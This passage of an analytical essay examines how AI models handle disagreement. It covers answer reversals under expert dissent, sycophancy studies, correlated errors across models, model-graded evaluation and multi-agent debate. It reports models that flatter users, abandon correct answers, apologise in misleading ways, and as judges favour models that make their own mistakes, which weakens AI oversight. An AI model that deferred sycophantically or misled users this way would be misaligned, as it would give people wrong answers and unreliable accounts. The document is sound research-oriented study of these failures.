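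GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reversed 2.8 per cent of its right answers when asked to reconsider, 10.0 per cent under anonymous dissent and 16.9 per cent under expert dissent. Expert dissent lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Tang and Lin tested the last four models in the table, which are newer, on a separate set of 250 questions with different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from the main test.

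| Model, under expert dissent | First answers right | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
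| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Only Claude Opus 4.8 gained accuracy. It reversed seven of its 249 answers, correcting four mistakes and making three new ones. If one of those corrections had been a mistake instead, its accuracy would have fallen. When Tang and Lin merely asked it to reconsider, it reversed right and wrong answers at the same rates as it did after the expert's dissent. Its small gain therefore seems to come from rereading the excerpt rather than from the dissent.

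The number of answers a model reverses is a poor measure of how much accuracy it loses. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 465 answers and GPT-4o-mini reversed 365, but Llama lost far less accuracy because nearly half of its reversals were corrections. The effect of the expert label also varied by model. Compared with anonymous dissent, the label lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by a further 5.2 points but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4 points.

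#### What the loss of accuracy does and doesn't prove

The dissenter in this experiment contradicts every answer, right or wrong, which a real peer wouldn't do, so the table doesn't prove that nearly all these models defer irrationally. If two peers each get 90 per cent of yes/no questions right and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 180 questions in 1,000, and each is right on 90 of those. A model that always switched to its peer's answer would lose 90 correct answers and gain 90. In Tang and Lin's test, the same model would also meet dissent on the other 820 questions, 810 of which it had answered correctly.

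Even a perfectly calibrated model could fail this test. Suppose it gives 800 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.7, so that 900 are right in all. A specialist then disagrees with the answers, and the model treats the specialist as right 80 per cent of the time. It sensibly reverses only the 200 answers with the lower confidence, which means abandoning 140 right answers and correcting 60 wrong ones. It has then reversed 60 per cent of its wrong answers and about 16 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.9, well short of nine. Its only mistake is treating the description of the specialist as accurate. Tang and Lin accept this point, noting that a Bayesian can rationally update on an expert label, by an amount that depends on how reliable such experts are.

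The imaginary model still does much better than most of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was hardly more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, which suggests that its reversals had little to do with how well founded its answers were. Confidence figures from a different experiment, reported in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, are consistent with this. Models' initial stated confidence averaged 97.4 per cent for answers they kept and 96.7 per cent for answers they gave up by conforming to others. If a model is barely more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, or if its confidence has little effect on which answers it gives up, disagreement will make it abandon right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

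Drawing answers at random makes this worse. Tang and Lin logged the scores that two of the models gave to "yes" and "no". In 63 per cent of Llama's reversals under expert dissent, and 27 per cent of Mistral's, the model still scored its first answer higher. Dissent had narrowed the gap between the scores, which made the other answer more likely to be drawn. Such a model may have lowered its credence in its first answer from 0.9 to 0.6, which could be a reasonable response to a peer, and then printed the less likely answer.

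### Advice from a source of known reliability

A fairer test includes information about how reliable the other party is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then told the model that another model with a stated accuracy had given the same answer or the opposite one. They left the model's own first answer visible in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others.

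When a question has two possible answers and the two parties' mistakes are independent, it is rational to change your answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than your confidence in your own answer. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. She should divide her odds of 4 to 1 by the adviser's odds of 7 to 3. The result is about 1.7 to 1, or 63 per cent confidence, so she should keep her answer but hold it less firmly.

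Gemma changed its answer much too easily when it couldn't see its first answer. If an adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time disagreed, the model switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.96. The right threshold was 0.7. Gemma's threshold was 0.92 for an adviser that was right 60 per cent of the time, and 0.77 even for one that was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Some of this switching was noise, since the model occasionally changed its answer with no advice at all. But opposing advice also moved its confidence too far, on average about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem allows, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

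When the model could see its first answer, it changed that answer under opposing advice in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer without any advice left its confidence about 0.21 too high. Christensen's diner would make a similar mistake if he treated his own $43 as new evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) documents a related bias in six open models, which were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Elga's track-record argument against favouring oneself applies here unchanged.

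The two errors have opposite effects. When Gemma could see its own answer and an adviser disagreed, it ended up only slightly overconfident on average, because seeing its answer had offset most of its overreaction to the advice. A developer who checked only the final confidence could easily conclude that the model weighs advice well. These are older models, but the experiment gives a clear standard for newer ones, because the prompt states the adviser's reliability, so anyone can calculate the right response.

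### Experts, friends and other models

Usually the only information a model has about whoever disagrees with it is a label, such as "expert" or "friend". Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models how one, three, five or nine others had answered a yes/no question, and described those others as human experts, friends or other language models. Each group was unanimous, and a random half of the groups were wrong. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the experts' answer to 37 per cent of reading questions, 39 per cent of multi-step reasoning questions and 64 per cent of moral questions. When the wrong group was nine other language models, the figures were 16, 16 and 39 per cent. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

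In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave the models under test opposite answers. The models seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did change it on reading questions, they chose the human's answer 91 per cent of the time if the human was an expert, but the other language model's answer 60 per cent of the time if the human was a friend.

Bajaj and Tiganj call it harmful conformity when a model follows a mistaken group. This harms accuracy, but it isn't obviously irrational. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and nine experts all disagree with it. If it takes each expert to be right only 60 per cent of the time, and to have judged independently, each dissent carries odds of 1.5 to 1. Together the nine carry odds of 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38 to 1, which easily outweighs the model's 9 to 1. On those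 assumptions a model should nearly always change its answer. These models mostly didn't, so they may have given the experts too little weight.

A model given the relevant passage could also reason like Christensen's diner with the calculator. If nine experts contradict a plain text, perhaps the prompt's description of them is false. That would justify resisting the experts, but also resisting an unlikely-looking consensus of nine models or nine friends. The experiment can't show whether the model reasoned in anything like this way.

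Models respond to details about a source's reliability. Tang and Lin found that Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8 per cent of its answers when an expert said it was wrong, 1.4 per cent when they added that the expert might be wrong, and 8.8 per cent when they mentioned the expert's good track record. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 13.6, 9.2 and 15.2 per cent. Both models adjusted in the right direction. Tang and Lin also attributed the same argument to an anonymous source and to an expert. The expert label still raised the reversal rate by about five percentage points for three models and by an average of two points for the four newer ones. A speaker's title should matter less when a model can see and check the argument than when it has only an answer, but it can still matter because an expert is less likely to have overlooked something.

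### When the user disagrees

Most of the people who tell a model that it is wrong are its users. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user more than the evidence warrants, and many explain it as a side effect of training models to win people's approval. But a user's opinion is also testimony, so it is rational for the model to move some way towards it.

Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy by presenting the same opinion twice, once as a named stranger's and once as the user's, and checking whether the model shifts further towards the user's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing the opinion to the user instead of the stranger multiplied the odds of the favoured outcome by about 1.07 on average, which would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.52. For a very small Llama model the factor was about 3.2, enough to raise 0.5 to 0.76. The Llama model's shift looks like plain deference,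 because nothing in the prompt suggested that the user knew more than the stranger.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a tendency to please the user explains less of models' deference than people assume. They gave four recent models a wrong answer to a factual question and varied who endorsed it. The models followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and lookup tools far more often than the user. They also followed sources more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When the prompt said that only a private grader would see the reply, the user's mistaken claim influenced the models about as much. If they were trying to please the user, it should have influenced them less. The models seem instead to treat an unsupported assertion as better evidence than it is.

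#### Apologies, softening and retreat

A model's reply to a user who disagrees doesn't reliably show whether the model has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to scripted challenges. They distinguish six kinds of challenge: a user can deny that a claim is true, question the evidence for it, question the model's competence, say that the claim contradicts established knowledge, deny that the model is qualified to advise, or accuse the model of giving harmful advice.

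A second language model then labelled each reply. The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with another in 1.5 per cent. These responses correspond roughly to keeping a belief, lowering confidence in it, giving it up and adopting the other party's view. Human annotators also found it hard to tell keeping a claim from softening it. In 85 per cent of replies the models praised, apologised to or otherwise sided with the user. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 59 per cent of those kept the original claim.

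If a model apologises without changing its view, the apology is neither a rational response nor deference. It can still mislead a user, who may take it for a correction.

About 96 per cent of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, but that doesn't mean they should have ignored the challenges. Suppose that in everyday use people reject 60 per cent of a model's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. A rejection is then 12 times as likely if the answer is wrong, so it should cut the model's odds of being right from 24:1 to 2:1, a credence of about 0.67. That large loss of confidence supports softening the claim or checking it again, but not adopting the opposite claim. Across factual questions, explanations and advice, the rate at which models dropped a claim altogether ranged from 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 40 per cent for DeepSeek 7B, an older and much smaller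 model.

How a model responds should also depend on the kind of challenge. "You're not qualified to advise on this" is a reason for doubt only if the model is badly placed to judge. On requests for advice, this challenge did more than any other to make models concede, while questioning their evidence made them keep their position more often than usual. Some of that may be reasonable, since a model can answer a question about its evidence by providing some. In health and law, the models often responded to a challenge by referring the user to a professional, which can be sensible whoever is right.

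A model is most clearly just deferring when the pressure on it is irrelevant to the question. When Sokol and colleagues told models that friends must trust each other, some agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Some newer models resisted pressure that had worked on earlier ones.

### Making models harder to push around

Making models more stubborn would prevent good revisions as well as bad ones. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half of the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and on those the prompt suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 per cent of the time. Opus would do far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it rejected most of the well-supported corrections and distinguished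 less between the two sources than Sonnet did. A model that responded well to disagreement would resist bare assertions as Opus does, but its readiness to accept good sources would be closer to Sonnet's.

It may be difficult to make a model less sycophantic without making it resist good corrections. Prompts that warned models against agreeing with the user also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers. Setting these weights to zero made the models less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer good corrections.

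Tang and Lin got better results in one test by directing three models back to the first-order evidence, telling them to revise an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. Harmful reversals under expert dissent fell from 171 to 76, while corrections rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the dissenter also gave an argument, and it is of little use when there is no text to check.

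*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method closer to Elga's advice to settle how far you trust yourself before you know what the dispute is. The agent records its claims, its evidence and its confidence in each before it reads the user's reply, so the user's displeasure can't have influenced the record. One risk, suggested by the experiments with Gemma, is that a model may become more confident in an answer just from seeing it again, but the recorded evidence at least gives it something to recheck.

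## Whether AI models are one another's peers

The weight an AI agent should give to another model's disagreement depends on how often that model is right and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If a peer is anyone equally likely to get a question right, a second run of the same model is a peer. But its answer adds little evidence, because whatever caused an error in the first run will probably cause the same error in the second. Another model's answer deserves full weight only if the two models are similarly accurate on this kind of question and mostly make different mistakes.

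Overall test scores establish neither. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models may each get half the questions right but have no correct answers in common.

### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries. Suppose that several judges answer a yes/no question, that each is right more than half the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. As the number of judges grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. With five judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right add up to:

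0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421

So the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, the figure is 98 per cent.

Now suppose that half the time all five judges copy a single answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.942 + 0.5 × 0.8 of cases, or about 87 per cent. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the panel's accuracy above 90 per cent, because half the time the whole panel is only as accurate as one judge.

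The usual summary of this loss comes from survey statistics. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that they always err together, then:

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In the copying example *r* is 0.5, so the five judges count as 5/3, or about 1.7. Even an unlimited number would count as only 1/*r*, which is two.

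This number describes how much the panel's average error rate would vary from one sample of questions to another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. For example, the five copying judges count as fewer than two votes, but their majority is right 87 per cent of the time, while two fully independent judges who toss a coin when they disagree are right 80 per cent of the time.

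### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On a public leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 13 per cent expected if models chose at random among the wrong options. On a second public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 33 per cent. One pair of models from different companies chose the same wrong option in 99.9 per cent of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

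Random choice is too easy a standard, however, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong option that two people who had never met might both choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares models' shared mistakes with how strongly each wrong option attracts models in general. This adjustment matters a good deal in some subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, often because that option was attractive.

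Goel and colleagues also adjusted for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree by chance. Their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so independent models score 0. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for shared developers, shared architecture and similar size.

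In a 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair was better. The models agreed with the reference answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together count as about 1.4 independent votes.

A larger panel did only slightly better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine count as 2.2 independent votes. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so on ambiguous sentences the models may have shared a defensible reading rather than a mistake.

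#### One model, one family or several developers

Asking one model the same question again gives the least independent second opinion. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, about 350 times each. Thirty answers from one model counted as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models as 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7 per cent. If the errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by at least 74 per cent. Instead, a model's answers to each question varied at random around a shared error, which averaging can't remove.

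Changing to another developer's model helps less than one might expect. The table also includes two other comparisons, from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) and *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026). The tasks and models differ between rows, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Source and measure | Same model | Same family or developer | Different families or developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, correlation of errors | 0.91 | – | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |
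| *LLMs as a Jury*, correlation of errors | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Kohli, correlation of errors | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, correlation of errors, leading models | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, same wrong answer when both are wrong | – | 42.0% | 43.9% |

In each of Kohli's three most closely matched pairs, the two models came from different developers. The closest pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.60. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the mistakes of a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, were more like those of a model from Google's Gemma family than those of a smaller Qwen model. Having different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent.

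A difference in ability seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right on just 66 per cent of the pairs. If a leading model is 92 per cent confident and a small model with an independent 66 per cent record disagrees, the leading model's odds of being right fall from 11.5 to 1 to about 6 to 1, so it should still be 86 per cent confident. In these results, the only models accurate enough to be a leading model's peers share many of its errors.

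Models may also be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance, which was 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. The newer models in the sample were also mostly stronger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of ability. Their agreement with human readers had grown by a similar factor, which suggests that some of the convergence comes from models getting better.

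#### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong and several models answer correctly, they will be scored as making the same mistake. When models are very accurate, a few such cases can greatly increase the measured correlation between their errors. For example, if every model is really right 95 per cent of the time on yes/no questions, their mistakes are independent, and 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, the models will appear to be right about 92 per cent of the time and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33.

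Errors in the answer key probably don't explain most of the correlation in the experiments with weaker models. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of their questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing these changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent. Such errors could explain more of the correlation for the leading models, which make few mistakes. A correlation of 0.56 is therefore better read as a measure of how often these models disagree with the key together than of how often they are wrong together.

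### What agreement and dissent are worth

Shared errors make agreement much less informative, but they can leave the force of dissent unchanged. Take two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes/no questions, and compare independent errors with a correlation of 0.5:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
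| Chance that they are right if they agree | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Chance that either one is right if they disagree | 50% | 50% |

When models' errors are correlated, agreement raises a model's confidence from 90 to 94 per cent, while disagreement lowers it to 50. Similar models disagree half as often as independent ones, but when they do, exactly one is wrong and neither has the better record. Agreement from ten similar models is therefore only weak evidence that a model is right. If an equally accurate model then disagrees for independent reasons, its answer may deserve as much weight as the whole group's.

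In Kohli's results, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9 per cent of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent. On the other 681 items, where at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. Dissent may have been mainly a sign that an item was hard.

Comparing a model's answers with another model's can also reveal errors that don't show up when the first model answers repeatedly. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tried to predict which answers a small model had got wrong. It scored each method by how often the method ranked a right answer above a wrong one, with guessing scoring 0.5. For Mistral 7B, the consistency of 100 repeated answers scored 0.70, and agreement with two larger models from other families scored 0.82. Agreement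 scored higher than consistency for four of the five small models. The larger models were probably also more accurate, so consulting them is closer to consulting an expert than a peer.

If a weaker model fails every problem that a stronger one fails, then whenever only one of them is right, it is the stronger one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Their totals were close, but Astra was right on all three problems that only one of them solved. Three problems are too few to establish a rule, and Opus lost one of them by running out of output space. Still, the example shows why it is better to count how often each model is right when they disagree than to compare their total scores.

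### Why a model can't mark its own peers

To find out whether another model is its peer, a model needs a record of that model's answers and some way to check them. Developers often save effort by having one model grade another's answers without an answer key. The grading model then relies on opinions that the other model may dispute, which violates Independence.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for scoring other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the first, because it counted the wrong answers they shared with it as right. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the first model had made a mistake. Elga's race judge makes the same mistake when she scores her friend against her own verdicts.

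The effect is large enough to reverse rankings. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. Across 39 models, the nine judges gave higher marks to those that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. So a model that chose which other models to consult would tend to choose those whose agreement is the weakest evidence that it is right.

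### Whether an AI can be a person's peer

Kelly's definition of a peer requires thoughtfulness, and it is hard to say whether a language model can be thoughtful. Someone who doubts it may prefer to treat the model as an instrument, but that makes less difference to her credence than it might seem. Christensen's two watches are instruments, and their readings count equally. If a system is right as often as a person on some kind of question, a different answer from it should lower her confidence whether or not it understands anything. If it is right more often, she should move her credence more than halfway towards the system's, as she would with an expert.

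A stronger reason for treating AI systems differently is that their track records may not predict how well they do on a new case. A physicist who can do a hard calculation can nearly always do the easier steps before it, but an AI agent can fail at steps where failure is less expected. On one of the physics problems, set in four dimensions, two of the weaker agents used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. An expert who spots this error can discount the agents' result, as the diner can discount the answer of $450.

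#### When the experts' solutions were wrong

Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it failed. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected the errors, and Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

The experts' solutions were serving as the answer key, so marking Astra wrong for departing from them would have assumed that the disputed reasoning was correct. Rechecking the solutions was better, and it also gave a rough idea of how much weight Astra's dissent deserved. Astra was right on all but one of the problems where its answer differed from an expert's first solution. On that record, Astra counts as an expert rather than a peer for calculations of this kind.

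Astra's performance on the problems doesn't make it an expert on physics as a whole, because they had definite answers and mostly called for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents are much weaker at choosing which problems are worth solving. A physicist could reasonably defer to Astra about an integral and still trust her own judgement about whether the integral matters.

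#### When forecasters and bots tied

Forecasting gives a cleaner comparison because events show which forecasts were right. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals' team scored 0.26 points more per question. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 93 per cent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a separate test.

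The two teams look like peers, but not all of their members do. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Someone who hears that "AI" disagrees with her forecast needs to know which bots disagree and how accurate they have been recently. The best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by about one in spring 2026, so a forecaster who relied on a year-old record would have given them far too little weight.

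People and bots with the same average score may still make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters both give a 70 per cent chance to events that happen 70 per cent of the time, their errors match exactly even though neither has misjudged anything. Still, the gap between the bots' correlation and people's suggests that a person may often add more to a bot's forecast than a second bot would.

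### How a clinician should take a system's dissent

Suppose that 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have a serious condition. The clinician misses it in 20 per cent of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses it in 5 per cent of those who don't. For a diagnostic system, both rates are 10 per cent. The clinician decides that a patient doesn't have the condition, and the system then reports that the patient does.

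Of every 10,000 patients, she clears 9,025 who are well and 100 who are ill, so before she sees the report she should put the chance that she has missed something at about 1 per cent. If she and the system err independently, it will flag about 900 of the healthy patients she has cleared and 90 of the ill ones. The chance that this patient is ill is therefore about 9 per cent. She can still believe that the patient is well, but her confidence should fall from 99 to 91 per cent, which is low enough to justify a further test if it is safe and the condition is dangerous.

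Splitting the difference, which would leave the clinician close to 50 per cent, would be a serious mistake here, even though she and the system might seem to be near peers. She is right about 94 per cent of patients overall and the system about 90, but the condition is rare and most of the system's reports of it are false alarms. The chance that the patient is ill also depends on which ill patients each of them misses. If the system flagged only 50 of the 100 she missed, because some show no signs that either could detect, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

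Under Independence, she can discount the system further if, for example, the record it used contained another patient's blood results, or if she examined the patient and it had only a scan. If it gives a reason, such as a shadow on the scan that she overlooked, she should look at the scan again, because the shadow is first-order evidence she can assess for herself.

She should also write down her own opinion before she reads the system's, because reading it first may sway her and make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Being responsible for the patient gives her a reason to check carefully, but it doesn't make her more likely to be right. The clinic can improve all these estimates by recording the cases where the two disagree and finding out later who was right.

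## Votes and debates among models

When several models give different answers, a developer can take the most common one, or let the models read one another's answers and try again. A vote only counts answers, but an exchange could also bring out the reasons behind them, depending on what the models share and how they respond to it.

### How ideal reasoners come to agree

In the best case, described by Aumann's theorem, Bayesians who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree once their credences are common knowledge. They can reach agreement by announcing their credences in turn and updating after each announcement.

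Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and cards 1 and 4 win a prize. Nora can see only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Omar can see only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other has. The card is a 1, so Nora's credence in a win is 1/2. Omar knows only that the card is a 1, 2 or 3, so his credence is 1/3.

1. Nora announces 1/2. Omar learns nothing, because she would have said the same if the card had been high.
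2. Omar announces 1/3. Nora learns that the card isn't a 4, which she already knew, so she stays at 1/2.
3. Nora announces 1/2 again. If the card had been a 3, Omar's announcement would have ruled out the 4 for her, and she would now have said 0. So Omar can rule out the 3, which leaves 1 and 2, and he moves to 1/2.

They now agree, and only Omar has changed his probability. Averaging would have put them both at 5/12, and Upco would have put them at 1/3, but their combined evidence supports 1/2. Nora's second announcement was informative even though she only repeated a number, because it showed that Omar's news had not changed her probability.

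People can also agree without sharing what they know. Suppose Omar instead sees whether the number is odd or even. With card 1, he and Nora both start with a credence of 1/2. They would start there with any other card too, so they could repeat their credences forever and learn nothing. If she said "low" and he said "odd", they would both know that the card had won.

Copies of one language model that receive the same prompt have no private evidence like Nora's. Their answers differ because each copy generates its words partly at random and may follow a different line of reasoning. One copy can help another by supplying a step it missed or pointing out a mistake, which it can't do by giving only its answer.

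### How multi-agent debate works

*Multi-agent debate* is the usual name for letting models respond to one another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which comes from Yilun Du and colleagues. With the vote that usually follows, it has four steps:

1. Each model answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. Each model receives the question again, along with its own answer and the others', and gives a new answer.
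3. The models repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree.
4. The system returns the most common final answer.

The participants, usually called agents, are often copies of a single model. In some designs each agent sees only a few of the others, and in others a central agent combines everyone's answers. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a contest between models in front of a judge, which is a different procedure.)

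A debate among models is a discussion followed by a vote. To find out what the discussion contributes, one has to compare the result with a vote on the answers the models gave before it.

### Why counting answers doesn't help on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a simple mathematical reason why the discussion might contribute nothing. In its model, each agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer.

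Suppose an agent has *S* counts, and a share *p* of them is on the right answer. It reads *n* answers from agents that are also right with an average probability of *p*. On average *pn* of those answers will be right, so the agent's expected new share is:

(*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

The expected share is the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

For example, take an agent with three counts on the right answer and two on a wrong one, which amounts to a credence of 0.6. It reads five answers from agents with the same mix. On average three will be right, which gives it six right counts out of ten, or 0.6 again. In any particular debate the credence may rise or fall:

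| Right answers among the five | Probability | New credence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |

A vote on the five first answers is right when at least three of them are right, which happens 68 per cent of the time. If the agents debate for one round before voting, this falls to 67 per cent. Everyone has read the same five answers and moved in the same direction, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together. The chance that all five are wrong rises from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent. Unanimous answers become more common, but the share that are right falls from 88 to 84 per cent.

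An agent in this model uses a form of linear averaging to combine its own share with the share of each answer it reads. If it treated the others as independent peers and multiplied their odds, it would adopt the majority's answer. Its own accuracy would then rise from 60 to 68 per cent, but the group would do no better than a vote.

The result therefore holds for agents that only count answers. An agent that could tell which argument was sound would do better, so only an experiment can show how far the model fits real debates.

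### Tests of debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model debate questions from seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and judging replies. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could see every answer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
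| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting beat debate for both models, and longer debates did worse. But Qwen's average depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99 per cent and two rounds of debate scored 76, worse than a single agent. On the other six benchmarks together, two rounds of debate scored 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. Llama's debates trailed its votes by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

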